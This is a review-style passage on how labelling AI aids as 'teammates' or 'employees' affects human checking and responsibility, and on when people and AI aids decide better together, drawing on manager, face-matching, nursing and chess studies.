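The draft dates the experiment to January 2025, but the correct year is probably 2026, because The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Wiles first came across AI employees at a conference the previous October.

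The main measure of checking combines two rates. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even when the aid was called a tool, these experienced managers missed more than half of the errors on average. Their precision averaged 0.70, recall 0.41 and F1 0.48. A manager who flagged ten passages in documents containing 20 errors, seven of them correctly, would have similar scores, with a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47.

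Across the whole sample, the AI-employee label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.003 lower under that label than under the tool label (95% confidence interval about −0.040 to 0.034), so a large average loss is unlikely.

Wiles and colleagues then split the managers by whether their organisations listed AI agents on a chart. The next table shows effects as differences from the tool label in percentage points, with F1 multiplied by 100. The intervals were calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

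| Outcome | Effect where no AI is on the chart | Effect where AI is on the chart | Difference between the two effects (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score | +1.5 | −6.9 | −8.4 (−16.0 to −0.8) |
| Asking for another reviewer | −3.1 | +22.1 | +25.1 (8 to 42) |
| Responsibility given to oneself | +0.5 | −9.3 | −9.8 (−20.1 to 0.4) |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +1.7 | +8.4 | +6.7 (−0.7 to 14.2) |

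In the firms with AI on the chart, F1 was 0.44 under the tool label, so the 6.9-point loss was a drop of about 16%. The share of planted errors that managers caught fell from 37% to about 30%. In the survey, these managers had been slightly more likely than others to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%).

Nearly everyone wanted another reviewer when asking was free, so Wiles and colleagues tied reward tickets to the request. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. In firms with AI on the organization chart, half of the managers asked when the AI was labelled a tool, and about 72% asked when it was labelled an employee. The second group's requests also matched their performance better, but this doesn't show better judgement, because most managers probably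 caught fewer than half of the errors, and asking was therefore usually the right choice.

To measure responsibility, the researchers had managers divide 100 points among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system. When the AI was on the chart and labelled a tool, managers took 51 points themselves and gave it 19. When it was labelled an employee, they took about 42 and gave it about 27. An AI system can't lose its job or be sued, so Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between whom people blame and who can answer for the mistake. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

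The word "employee" does not seem to cause the problem by itself. In the same firms, managers who thought a human employee had written the documents did no worse than under the tool label. Their F1 score was about five points higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

About 89% of managers already wanted to adopt AI tools under the tool label, and the AI-employee label did not significantly change that, their excitement about AI or their worries about job security. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that companies hope giving AI agents human traits will make staff more willing to accept them. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points.

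### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The average and subgroup results are consistent, since a loss of 6.9 points for 23% of managers and a gain of 1.5 for the other 77% give an average change of −0.4. But the gain of 1.5 could easily be due to chance, and the loss is estimated from few people. If the share of firms with AI on the chart was the same in the experiment as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. The interval for the difference in F1 runs from less than one point to 16, so "16% less error detection" is a rough estimate.

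The evidence that responsibility shifted is weaker still. Both intervals for the difference between the two kinds of firm include zero, and Wiles and colleagues count these results as significant only at the looser 10% level. The rise in requests for another reviewer is the best supported of the four results.

Subgroup results also need caution because researchers can divide a sample in many ways. If a label has no effect, someone who tries four unrelated divisions has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one significant difference on a given outcome. Wiles and colleagues had a reason for their division, because they expected a job title to matter only where people find it believable. They also divided managers by daily AI use, technology industry and firm size, and none of these divisions reproduced the whole pattern. However, they describe the outcomes as preregistered and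 do not say the same of the division that showed the pattern.

No one randomly assigned firms to put AI on their organization charts. Firms that do so are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers in the experiment were more often middle managers. Putting an agent on the chart may make the label credible, or these firms may employ people who respond to the label differently. The experiment therefore gives no direct estimate of what would happen if a hospital added its sepsis alert to a ward's staff list.

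The introductions also gave the tool and the AI employee different histories. Managers had "recently started" using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new program more closely than one that had done acceptable work for half a year. A cleaner test would give both the same history. On the other hand, only about three-quarters of the tool group correctly reported who had written the documents, which may have made any real effect of the labels look smaller.

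Some later accounts of the study omit the subgroup. In May 2026, members of the research team published *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) in Harvard Business Review. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of the article describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which the employee label led them to identify 18% fewer errors. The March draft gives a similar figure, a 19% fall in the share of errors caught, but only for firms with AI on the chart. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* is closer to the draft, reporting that most managers' behaviour barely changed.

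### Three routes from a label to less checking

If calling the aid a teammate does make people check it less, there are at least three possible reasons. People may think the aid has a mind and can check its own work. They may no longer feel responsible for mistakes. Or they may put in less effort because someone else seems to be doing the job.

The student experiments support the first step of the mind-perception route, from the word "teammate" to perceived agency, but they did not test the second, from perceived agency to less checking. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found that describing an AI as sentient did more to make people see a mind in it, while describing it as autonomous did more to make them feel threatened. "Teammate" might suggest both sentience and autonomy, which would fit its mixed effect on students'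 ratings. But managers did not worry more about their jobs when they read about ALEX-3, as they might have if threat were the main problem.

The managers' study emphasises responsibility as the explanation. According to HCAMag, Wiles compares the AI to a spreadsheet. People blame themselves for a mistake they make in a spreadsheet, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made the mistake. Kropp told Fortune that employees were essentially becoming lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology.

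One of the draft's tables complicates this account. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label led managers to shift 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI, clearly more than chance would explain, yet their F1 scores did not fall. This too is a subgroup result, but it suggests that people can blame an AI more and still check its work just as well.

The third route is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people searched images for defects, either alone or with a robot partner. Those working alone found about four in five defects, and those with the robot found about three in five. Both groups spent similar amounts of time searching, looked at similar proportions of the images, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Those with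 the robot had apparently looked without paying full attention. An airport that timed its officers or asked them about their effort could miss the same lapse. The experiment did not vary the robot's label, so it can't show whether calling the robot a partner adds to the effect of its presence.

Changing how a partner appears can affect people's effort even when its behaviour stays the same. In *Perceived Teammate Identity* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), all the teammates were computer algorithms, but people put in about a third less effort to compensate for teammates with human-like cues than for those plainly labelled as artificial. Getu and colleagues suggest that people found helping a seemingly human partner less rewarding in itself.

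The AI label increased effort in the experiment by Getu and colleagues, but it reduced effort in a different task. Brookings describes an experiment in which people rated three advertising slogans and could then volunteer one of their own. People found the task less meaningful and made less effort when the researchers credited the same slogans to AI rather than to a person. Making up for a weak teammate and offering an optional idea are different kinds of effort, and checking for errors may be a third.

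Working with AI does not always lead to loafing. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, gave seven groups of four people a chatbot for a brainstorming task. Some participants left the work to it, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to tell how common either behavior is.

Two studies in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) tested whether calling an AI a teammate increases loafing. In the first, 400 people screened venture-capital proposals with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. This study also examined whether perceived agency explained the effect and whether the effect depended on how subjective the task was. In the second, another 400 people moderated online content with an AI under one of the two labels, and with either low or high accountability for their work.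 The research title attributes loafing to the teammate label. According to the data description, the second study replicated the effect, but the description gives no effect sizes.

The second design is a good way to tell the routes apart. If the label works by shifting responsibility, it should do little harm to people who know they will have to answer for their decisions. If the label works by making the AI seem more capable, accountable people might still defer to the AI, because they would expect to be able to defend that choice.

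### Average trust and trust that fits

Most of these studies recorded attitudes, and the behaviour they recorded varied widely.

| Study | Attitudes | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flathmann and colleagues | Trust and acceptance | Tone of people's messages to the AI |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Trust and team cohesion | None, since people imagined the work |
| Harris-Watson and colleagues | Trust, usefulness and mind perception | None in the experiments, since students read a description |
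| Wiles and colleagues | Confidence in signing off, and responsibility | Errors caught, false alarms and requests for review |
| Nosratabadi | Perceived agency | Social loafing |

The trust results are averages, so they cannot show whether trust was calibrated. Of the behaviours measured, the managers' error checking is the closest to a measure of appropriate reliance, because recall falls when people accept what is wrong and precision falls when they reject what is right. Where AI was on the chart, the point estimates for recall and precision were both lower under the AI-employee label. Managers therefore seem to have checked less well, not just more leniently, since leniency would usually lower recall and raise precision. The change in precision is uncertain, however.

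Average trust can mislead. Suppose again that a face matcher is right for 99% of recent photographs and 80% of old ones, and that a fifth of travellers have old photographs. Officers who know the matcher as a tool expect it to be right 90% of the time for both kinds of photograph, while those who know it as a teammate expect 95% for both.

| Photographs | Actual accuracy | Error in the "tool" officers' estimate | Error in the "teammate" officers' estimate |
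| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent (80% of travellers) | 99% | 9 points | 4 points |
| Old (20% of travellers) | 80% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Weighted average | 95.2% | 9.2 points | 6.2 points |

The teammate label improves these officers' estimates on average but makes them worse for old photographs. An officer who is right 90% of the time alone would now expect the matcher to be more accurate than that with old photographs too, when it is less accurate. Researchers who asked only "How much do you trust the system?" would find higher trust, and those who compared the officers' estimates with the matcher's overall accuracy would find better calibration, but both would miss the danger that officers overestimate the matcher on old photographs.

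To find it, a researcher would have to assign the label at random, include cases the aid gets right and cases it gets wrong, and record which of its errors people catch. Wiles and colleagues did much of this for documents but did not ask managers where they expected ALEX-3 to make mistakes.

### The dispute over the word

People who favour the word "teammate" can point to research on human teams. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite evidence that a shared group name, or even matching pens and name tags, makes people more willing to listen to and accept a new member's ideas. This willingness is useful if people tend to ignore good advice, but it is less desirable in someone whose job is to catch the new member's mistakes.

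Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass warned in 2007 that the appeal of teams was "seductive". One of their objections, as Harris-Watson and colleagues describe it, is that AI has no personal needs. The managers' study gives this objection some practical weight. A human subordinate has a reputation and a salary to protect, so a manager can count on them having a motive to be careful. ALEX-3 has neither, so a manager who treats it as one more subordinate is relying on a motive it doesn't have.

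Ben Shneiderman worries that the word "teammate" raises expectations that AI cannot meet. That worry depends on people believing the label, and the participants who read Hoffmann and colleagues' descriptions mostly did not. In the managers' study, the harm appeared only where employers had already put AI agents on the organisation chart. A label that nobody takes seriously is probably harmless, though also pointless, so the risk seems greatest for organisations that make the label convincing.

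Some of the dispute is about definitions. One definition that Harris-Watson and colleagues cite reserves "teammate" for systems that make decisions with little or no human oversight. By that standard, a decision aid whose user is responsible for every decision could never be a teammate. The forum post *Tools or Teammates?* draws a similar line between automation, which needs human supervision, and autonomy. There are also proposed terms between "tool" and "teammate". Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest "support" or "assistant", and *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" for a system that both does work and helps others do it. Proponents of the sidekick metaphor report that it gave them new design ideas in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, but that doesn't show whether users check a sidekick's work any better.

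*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, a collection of essays by Naikar, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), asks in its title what the system should be like, which does not depend on what people call it. An airport could raise teamness without the label by letting officers question a "mismatch" and have the matcher compare a second photograph, even if everyone still calls it a tool. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, a study of text-based collaboration, likewise found that simple human-like features were not enough to motivate people to contribute. It recommends clear roles, training and routines for working with the AI.

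Wiles and colleagues' advice is compatible with either name. They recommend giving each AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and making rules that stop people from relying on a second reviewer instead of checking the work themselves. These precautions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

The best argument for keeping the word "teammate" is that people may not attempt teamwork unless they expect it. For example, players in Musick and colleagues' island game hardly signalled to their supposed AI teammates.

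If so, the label's effect should depend on the interface. On a screen with only "accept" and "reject", the word "teammate" can do little except change how readily an officer accepts. On a screen where the officer can ask for a second comparison, the word might prompt useful questions. An experiment could test this by giving each officer one of the two screens, calling the matcher either a "teammate" or a "tool", and counting how many of its errors the officer catches. If "teammate" led officers to catch more errors only on the second screen, there would be a case for using it there. If officers caught just as many errors on that screen with "tool", the airport would have no reason to use "teammate".

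## When a person and an aid decide better together

An officer who catches more of a face matcher's errors does not always make better decisions, because the same officer may also overturn more of its correct results. To find out, researchers compare the pair's joint decisions with what each would have decided alone. Complementarity is the result in which a person and an aid together decide better than either does alone. If L is the average loss, such as the share of decisions that are wrong, a pair achieves complementarity when

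L(joint) < min(L(person), L(aid))

Many studies test only whether the joint loss is lower than the person's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this weaker result human augmentation. If an officer who judges 75% of travellers correctly starts blindly following a matcher that judges 85% correctly, that counts as augmentation, even though the matcher alone would make the same decisions.

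Augmentation can still be the right standard. If the law requires an officer to approve every traveller, the airport cannot use the matcher alone, so it needs to know whether officers do better with it than without it. But people who expect a person and an AI to be more accurate together usually mean complementarity.

### Potential and realised complementarity

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, distinguish how much a person and an AI could improve on the better of the two working alone from how much they actually do. The possible improvement, called complementarity potential, equals the better partner's average loss when working alone, because perfect joint decisions would remove all of that loss.

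This potential has two parts. Inherent potential comes from cases in which the partner that is weaker overall has the better answer, so the pair only has to pick it. Collaborative potential is the loss that would remain even if the pair always picked the better answer, and removing it takes a new one. If b is the loss of the partner that is better overall in a given case, w is the other partner's loss, and there are N cases, then

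inherent potential = Σ max(0, b − w) / N

collaborative potential = Σ min(b, w) / N

The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that the pair realises, which is the better partner's average loss minus the joint loss.

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 decisions. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. Together they get nine wrong. They correct three of the eight errors that only the AI made and three of the five that both made, but they get two decisions wrong that the AI had right.

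| Number of decisions | Inherent | Collaborative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Realised | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Hemmer and colleagues subtract the two spoiled decisions from the three new correct ones, so the realised collaborative figure is 1. This can be misleading, because someone who ignores correct advice gets a negative collaborative score even though the problem was that they did not use the advice at all.

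In face matching, a pair can realise collaborative potential only if something, such as a second photograph, makes them abandon a shared wrong answer.

### Unequal information and unequal capability

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources. One partner may have information that the other lacks, as when a nurse can see that a patient is confused while the sepsis alert has only the health record. Or both partners may have the same information but process it differently.

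In an experiment on unequal information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI also estimated the prices, using each house's location, size and room counts. Everyone saw these details, and about half also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. Participants gave an estimate, saw the AI's and then adjusted their own.

| Measure | Without photographs | With photographs |
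| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Average error, AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Average error, together | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |

Only the participants who had photographs did significantly better with the AI than the AI did alone. Without the AI, these participants still did clearly worse than it did, so a weaker partner can improve a stronger one's decisions by having information the stronger one lacks.

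In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted images as, for example, a dog or a car. Half had help from an ordinary AI, and the rest from one that the researchers had trained to do well on images that people find difficult. Each AI misclassified four of the 15 images, and people working alone misclassified 30% of them. The joint error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the specially trained one.

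People could easily spot the special AI's errors. Participants had correctly classified 93% of the images it got wrong, compared with 24% of those the ordinary AI got wrong. They also realised more of the inherent potential with the special AI (89% against 58%).

This result isn't enough reason for an airport to buy this kind of matcher. On the full set of test images, the special AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. For the experiment, the researchers selected 15 images on which the two were equally accurate, so the results don't show whether people's corrections would make up for the special AI's extra errors.

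### The average result up to 2023

The best-known summary of the evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which MIT Sloan (2024) describes as the first large one on the question. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects are in standard deviations (Hedges' g), and a negative number means the pair did worse.

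| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

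On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. But the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how well any particular aid will work.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table, the most informative ones, with research that used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

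Simple arithmetic also plays a part. Suppose an aid is wrong in a share e of cases, and the person corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share o of its correct answers. Then

joint error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

and the pair does better than the aid only if

c / o > (1 − e) / e

To lower the error rate of an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, a person has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who corrects 60% of an aid's errors and overturns 5% of its correct answers would lower the first aid's error rate from 10% to 8.5%, but raise the second's from 1% to about 5.4%. So when an aid improves, a person who used to reduce its errors can start adding to them, even if the person's judgement hasn't changed.

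In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

The experiments predate today's AI models, which are better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern in the table holds, augmentation should now be easier to achieve and complementarity harder. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) still rely on this meta-analysis in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They conclude that complementarity does not emerge systematically in practice, although some newer experiments have achieved it.

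### Face matching

Face matching is a hard test of complementarity, because the system is often better than the officer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that people, including professionals, commonly get 10–20% of comparisons wrong even in good conditions. In the earlier face-matching experiments they review, people with a system's help never did better than the system alone. In one, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), the system's answers influenced participants even when the researchers had told them to ignore the system.

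Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with a real face-matching program that was right about 93% of the time. By the formula above, participants would have had to be about 13 times as likely to reject its wrong results as its correct ones to beat the program. As a group, they failed to beat it in all three experiments, because they rejected some of its correct results and accepted many of its wrong ones.

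The first experiment varied what people believed about the program's accuracy. Ninety-four participants, mostly students, each judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. They had no help in one block. In each of the other three, they saw results from a system that was supposedly 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants did best with the system of unknown accuracy, but the three did not differ significantly. They did significantly better with the "95%" and "unknown" systems than with no help, while the improvement with the "70%" system fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Telling officers a matcher's overall accuracy may therefore help little, perhaps because it doesn't indicate which results are wrong.

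Participants' accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower when the program was wrong than when it was right. Some of this gap may come from the faces, since pairs that a program gets wrong can be hard for people too. The program was wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs.

Kokje and colleagues point out that some participants did beat the program. Of the 94, 40 did so with help from the system of unknown accuracy and 30 with help from the "95%" system. But 30 also beat it in the block without help. Many of these people were probably good at matching faces or lucky in a block of only 48 pairs, so their success is weak evidence of complementarity.

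Real impostors are rare, and officers who seldom meet one might stop looking, so the second experiment varied how often mismatches appeared. In it, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, without knowing these proportions. The proportion of mismatches did not significantly affect accuracy, but when mismatches were rare, participants leaned towards answering "match". They were also worse at judging mismatches than matches throughout.

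These results are less reassuring than they seem. The 5% block contained only two mismatches, and the program was wrong about one of them. Someone who answered "match" every time would have scored 95% in that block, more than the program's 92.5%, while letting both impostors through. So the 29 participants who beat the program there may have been unable to spot impostors.

The third experiment tested whether more detailed advice helps. In half of the trials, 75 people saw the program's "match" or "mismatch" answer along with a percentage showing how similar it rated the two faces. Adding the percentage raised their accuracy by about one percentage point and made them more certain of their answers. But accuracy improved only when the program was right, and it was about 29 percentage points lower when the program was wrong.

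The percentage did contain a useful clue, because the program's errors tended to occur close to its cut-off between a match and a mismatch. However, a similarity of 58% does not look like a warning to someone who doesn't know the cut-off is 60%. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the system could refer only its uncertain cases to a person. This makes sense by the formula, because the system is wrong more often in those cases, so a person can be much less selective and still improve on it.

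### Who decides first

Another option is to have the officer decide before seeing the system's result. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence from other tasks that using AI as a second opinion makes people less likely to accept its errors. In face matching, early evidence suggests that the order changes how people rely on the system and how confident they are, but doesn't significantly change their overall accuracy. The earlier work by Salehi and colleagues did find an improvement in accuracy. Even if overall accuracy stays the same, deciding first could lead officers to catch more impostors but also delay more honest travellers.

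In an Arizona State University project, Myke Cohen and Nancy Cooke, who both helped develop the idea of teamness, are studying this in more detail. According to the Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency's *CHIMERAS*, they are varying who decides first and what kind of explanation the system gives. They use the Facewise face matcher and a program that looks for prohibited items in baggage. Participants include people recruited online and expert users, and tests at airports are planned. The project description does not give results.

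Cohen and Cooke's team is also improving the algorithms, because some earlier versions were less accurate than the security officers, and this limited what officers and algorithms could achieve together. Better algorithms will probably improve the joint decisions, but if the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, they will also make it harder for officers to add anything.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

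A study of nursing at Ohio State University shows how a person and an AI aid can have plenty of potential to decide well together and still fail to use it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten intensive-care cases and rate their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both or neither.

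Participants performed well if they showed more concern for patients heading for an emergency and less for other patients. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

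A fall of more than 100% is possible because the scale measures how well people told the two kinds of patient apart. Suppose that, without AI, nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% fall would close it, and a 110% fall would mean that nurses were slightly more concerned about the patients who were fine than about the emergencies.

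The AI did poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own. In Hemmer and colleagues' terms, these cases had inherent potential, because the nurses already had the right answer. But when the AI's prediction was misleading, the nurses got these cases wrong too.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even though participants could see data that did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less harm. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the patient's data, and that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. They do not attribute the results to laziness.

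Wrong recommendations did less harm in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, perhaps because its cases were borderline and participants would have got fewer of them right without help. The nursing participants were also mostly students, who may defer to a prediction more than experienced staff would, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

These figures describe the AI at its best and its worst, so they don't show its average effect. As a rough guide, if every prediction were either as helpful or as misleading as these extremes, the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about a third of predictions were misleading. Nurses' ratings could therefore improve overall even if they missed emergencies that they would have recognised without the AI. Morey and his colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results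 separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

### What happened to centaur chess

Amateurs with computers won the 2005 chess contest that Cohen and colleagues cite as an example of teamness. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, credited the winners' skill at directing their computers' analysis. Chess programs at the time still misjudged some positions that a person could recognise, such as blocked ones where progress required a long-term plan, so the amateurs had errors to correct.

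Chess programs have since become far stronger than any grandmaster, and they make fewer errors that a person could notice. Someone who overrides one today will usually replace a good move with a worse one. By the same arithmetic as before, a player who catches 60% of a program's bad moves and wrongly rejects 5% of its good ones improves the results of a program that errs on one move in ten but worsens those of a program that errs on one in 100.

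The main international body for correspondence chess allows players to use programs, and top-level games now nearly always end in draws. People may still contribute by choosing which lines to analyse, but when both sides play almost perfectly, their contribution would rarely change the result. The 2005 contest is therefore good evidence that complementarity was possible with the programs of that time, but not that it lasts.

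Chess may be unusually unfavourable to people in the long run, though, because the player and the program have the same information about the board. A better aid can remove a person's advantage in capability, but in medicine, for example, it cannot take a patient's confusion into account if nobody enters it in the record. In jobs where people have information that the aid lacks, complementarity may persist even when aids become much better.

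### Does teamness improve decisions?

Complementarity does not require teamness. In Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment, both groups used the same screen and could only keep or change the AI's answer, but one group's joint error rate was much lower because its AI made different errors. Likewise, the officer who overrides the face matcher only for old photographs does not need to ask it anything.

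The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI made from more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave significantly more accurate results than using either alone, because people and AI made different errors. A hospital could combine diagnoses this way without doctors having to interact with the model.

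A joint answer that is better than both separate answers does not prove teamness, because splitting the difference can produce the same result. For three of the 15 houses, the average joint estimate was more accurate than the person's or the AI's. If a house is worth $700,000, and the person says $600,000 and the AI says $780,000, the midpoint is $690,000, which is closer than either estimate.

This leaves open whether teamness improves decisions when it does occur. The Swiss intensive-care study linked speaking up after consulting the ventilator with better performance, but it was observational, so it doesn't show that one caused the other. The nursing and face-matching experiments changed what the aid displayed or what people believed about it, but participants had no way to question the aid, so these experiments don't show that teamness improves decisions either.

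The evidence that perceived teamness helps is no stronger. Neither the supposed AI teammate in the virtual spacecraft nor the "AI employee" label in the managers' study improved performance on average. The strongest results on joint decisions come from giving the partners different information or strengths.

### A framework, and doubts about the goal

In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues presented a broader framework for achieving complementarity. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* explains that the framework treats reasoning, memory and attention as processes that people and AI can share. At a checkpoint, for instance, a matcher could direct an officer's attention to doubtful pairs, a log could record past errors, and the officer could weigh the matcher's result against the traveller's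 explanation.

According to the framework, success depends on who is in the team, how well people's trust fits the AI, shared mental models, training and the structure of the task. It also recommends five steps:

- define the goals and constraints
- divide the roles
- organise what people attend to and when they question the AI
- build stores of shared knowledge
- keep training and evaluating the team.

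This checklist is sensible and connects ideas that researchers often study separately. But it would be hard to prove wrong, because any team's failure could be blamed on how the designer divided the roles. Ferrario and colleagues call the framework high-level and programmatic, and note that the evidence behind it is still at an early stage.

Ferrario and colleagues also doubt that complementarity should be the main goal. One objection is that people can measure it only once they know the right answers, so an officer can't use it to decide whether to trust the result on the screen. This is true of every accuracy figure, however, and past results can still help an airport choose between two designs.

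Their more serious objection is that complementarity is only relative. A poor officer and a poor matcher can achieve it by making slightly fewer errors together than either makes alone. An officer who always followed a perfect matcher would make no errors, but the pair would not achieve complementarity because it would do no better than the matcher alone. An airport that chose its equipment by complementarity alone could therefore end up with a worse matcher and more errors.

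The definition also ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve it. A second check of every face that cut errors from 50 to 49 per 1,000 travellers and doubled the queue would count as complementarity just as much as a quick check that halved the errors. Ferrario and colleagues recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", which takes account of the time, effort and training that a gain requires. They propose treating complementarity as one sign that a person and an AI are reliable together, alongside evidence such as tests in the intended setting and monitoring after updates.

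An overall gain can also hide a loss for some groups. The program that Kokje and colleagues used judged 93% of face pairs correctly, but 11 of its 14 errors were on pairs of Arab faces, which made up half of the set. People also tend to be worse at comparing faces from ethnic groups other than their own, and most of the participants were white. Officers like them could improve on the program overall while correcting few of its errors with Arab travellers, so an airport would need to measure the joint errors of officers and the program separately for each group.

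## Decision aids inside groups of people

Most experiments pair one person with one aid. Even Mastrianni and colleagues, in their trauma experiment, tested the 35 providers individually. But hospitals and control rooms usually introduce an aid into a group of people who already have ranks, habits and opinions of one another. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may tell a junior doctor, who then calls a consultant. Whether the patient gets antibiotics depends partly on how much each of them believes the others.

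### Seeing, voicing and challenging the output

The position of the screen affects who can check an aid. *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), published by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a system at The Alfred Hospital that displays prompts on a large overhead monitor. More than 40 algorithms generate the prompts from the patient's vital signs and information that a trauma nurse enters. Anyone who can see the monitor can notice when the team has not acted on a prompt. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, cite a randomised trial in which a large display of this kind reduced errors in trauma care. They also describe a simulation of an aid for gastrointestinal bleeding. Some team members said afterwards that they had been busy assessing the patient and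 had never used the aid.

Someone also has to enter information into the aid, and if that person falls behind, everyone who looks at the screen sees outdated information. Mastrianni (2024), in *Designing computerized support for identifying and treating patients with life-threatening injuries*, names data entry as one of the barriers that often limit the use of such systems, and designed alerts that remind staff to record critical findings promptly.

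When one person reads an aid's output aloud, the others may not know whose judgement they are hearing. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished between who speaks the words, who composed them and who is responsible for them. Wolf and colleagues describe how Murdoch and colleagues applied this distinction to telephone triage, where nurses asked callers questions that were largely determined by software. On a ward, if a nurse says "I think it's sepsis" but is only repeating an alert, a doctor who has already seen "high risk of sepsis" on a screen may mistake the nurse's words for a second opinion.

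Staff may have a reason not to mention that a conclusion came from an AI aid. *AI-Enhanced Continuing Professional Development as an Evolving Sociotechnical System* cites research by Yang and colleagues in which doctors who openly used AI were usually rated less competent, even though people agreed that AI was helpful. Describing the AI as a way to verify a decision reduced this penalty only moderately. But when doctors present an aid's conclusion as their own, their colleagues have a harder time knowing what to question.

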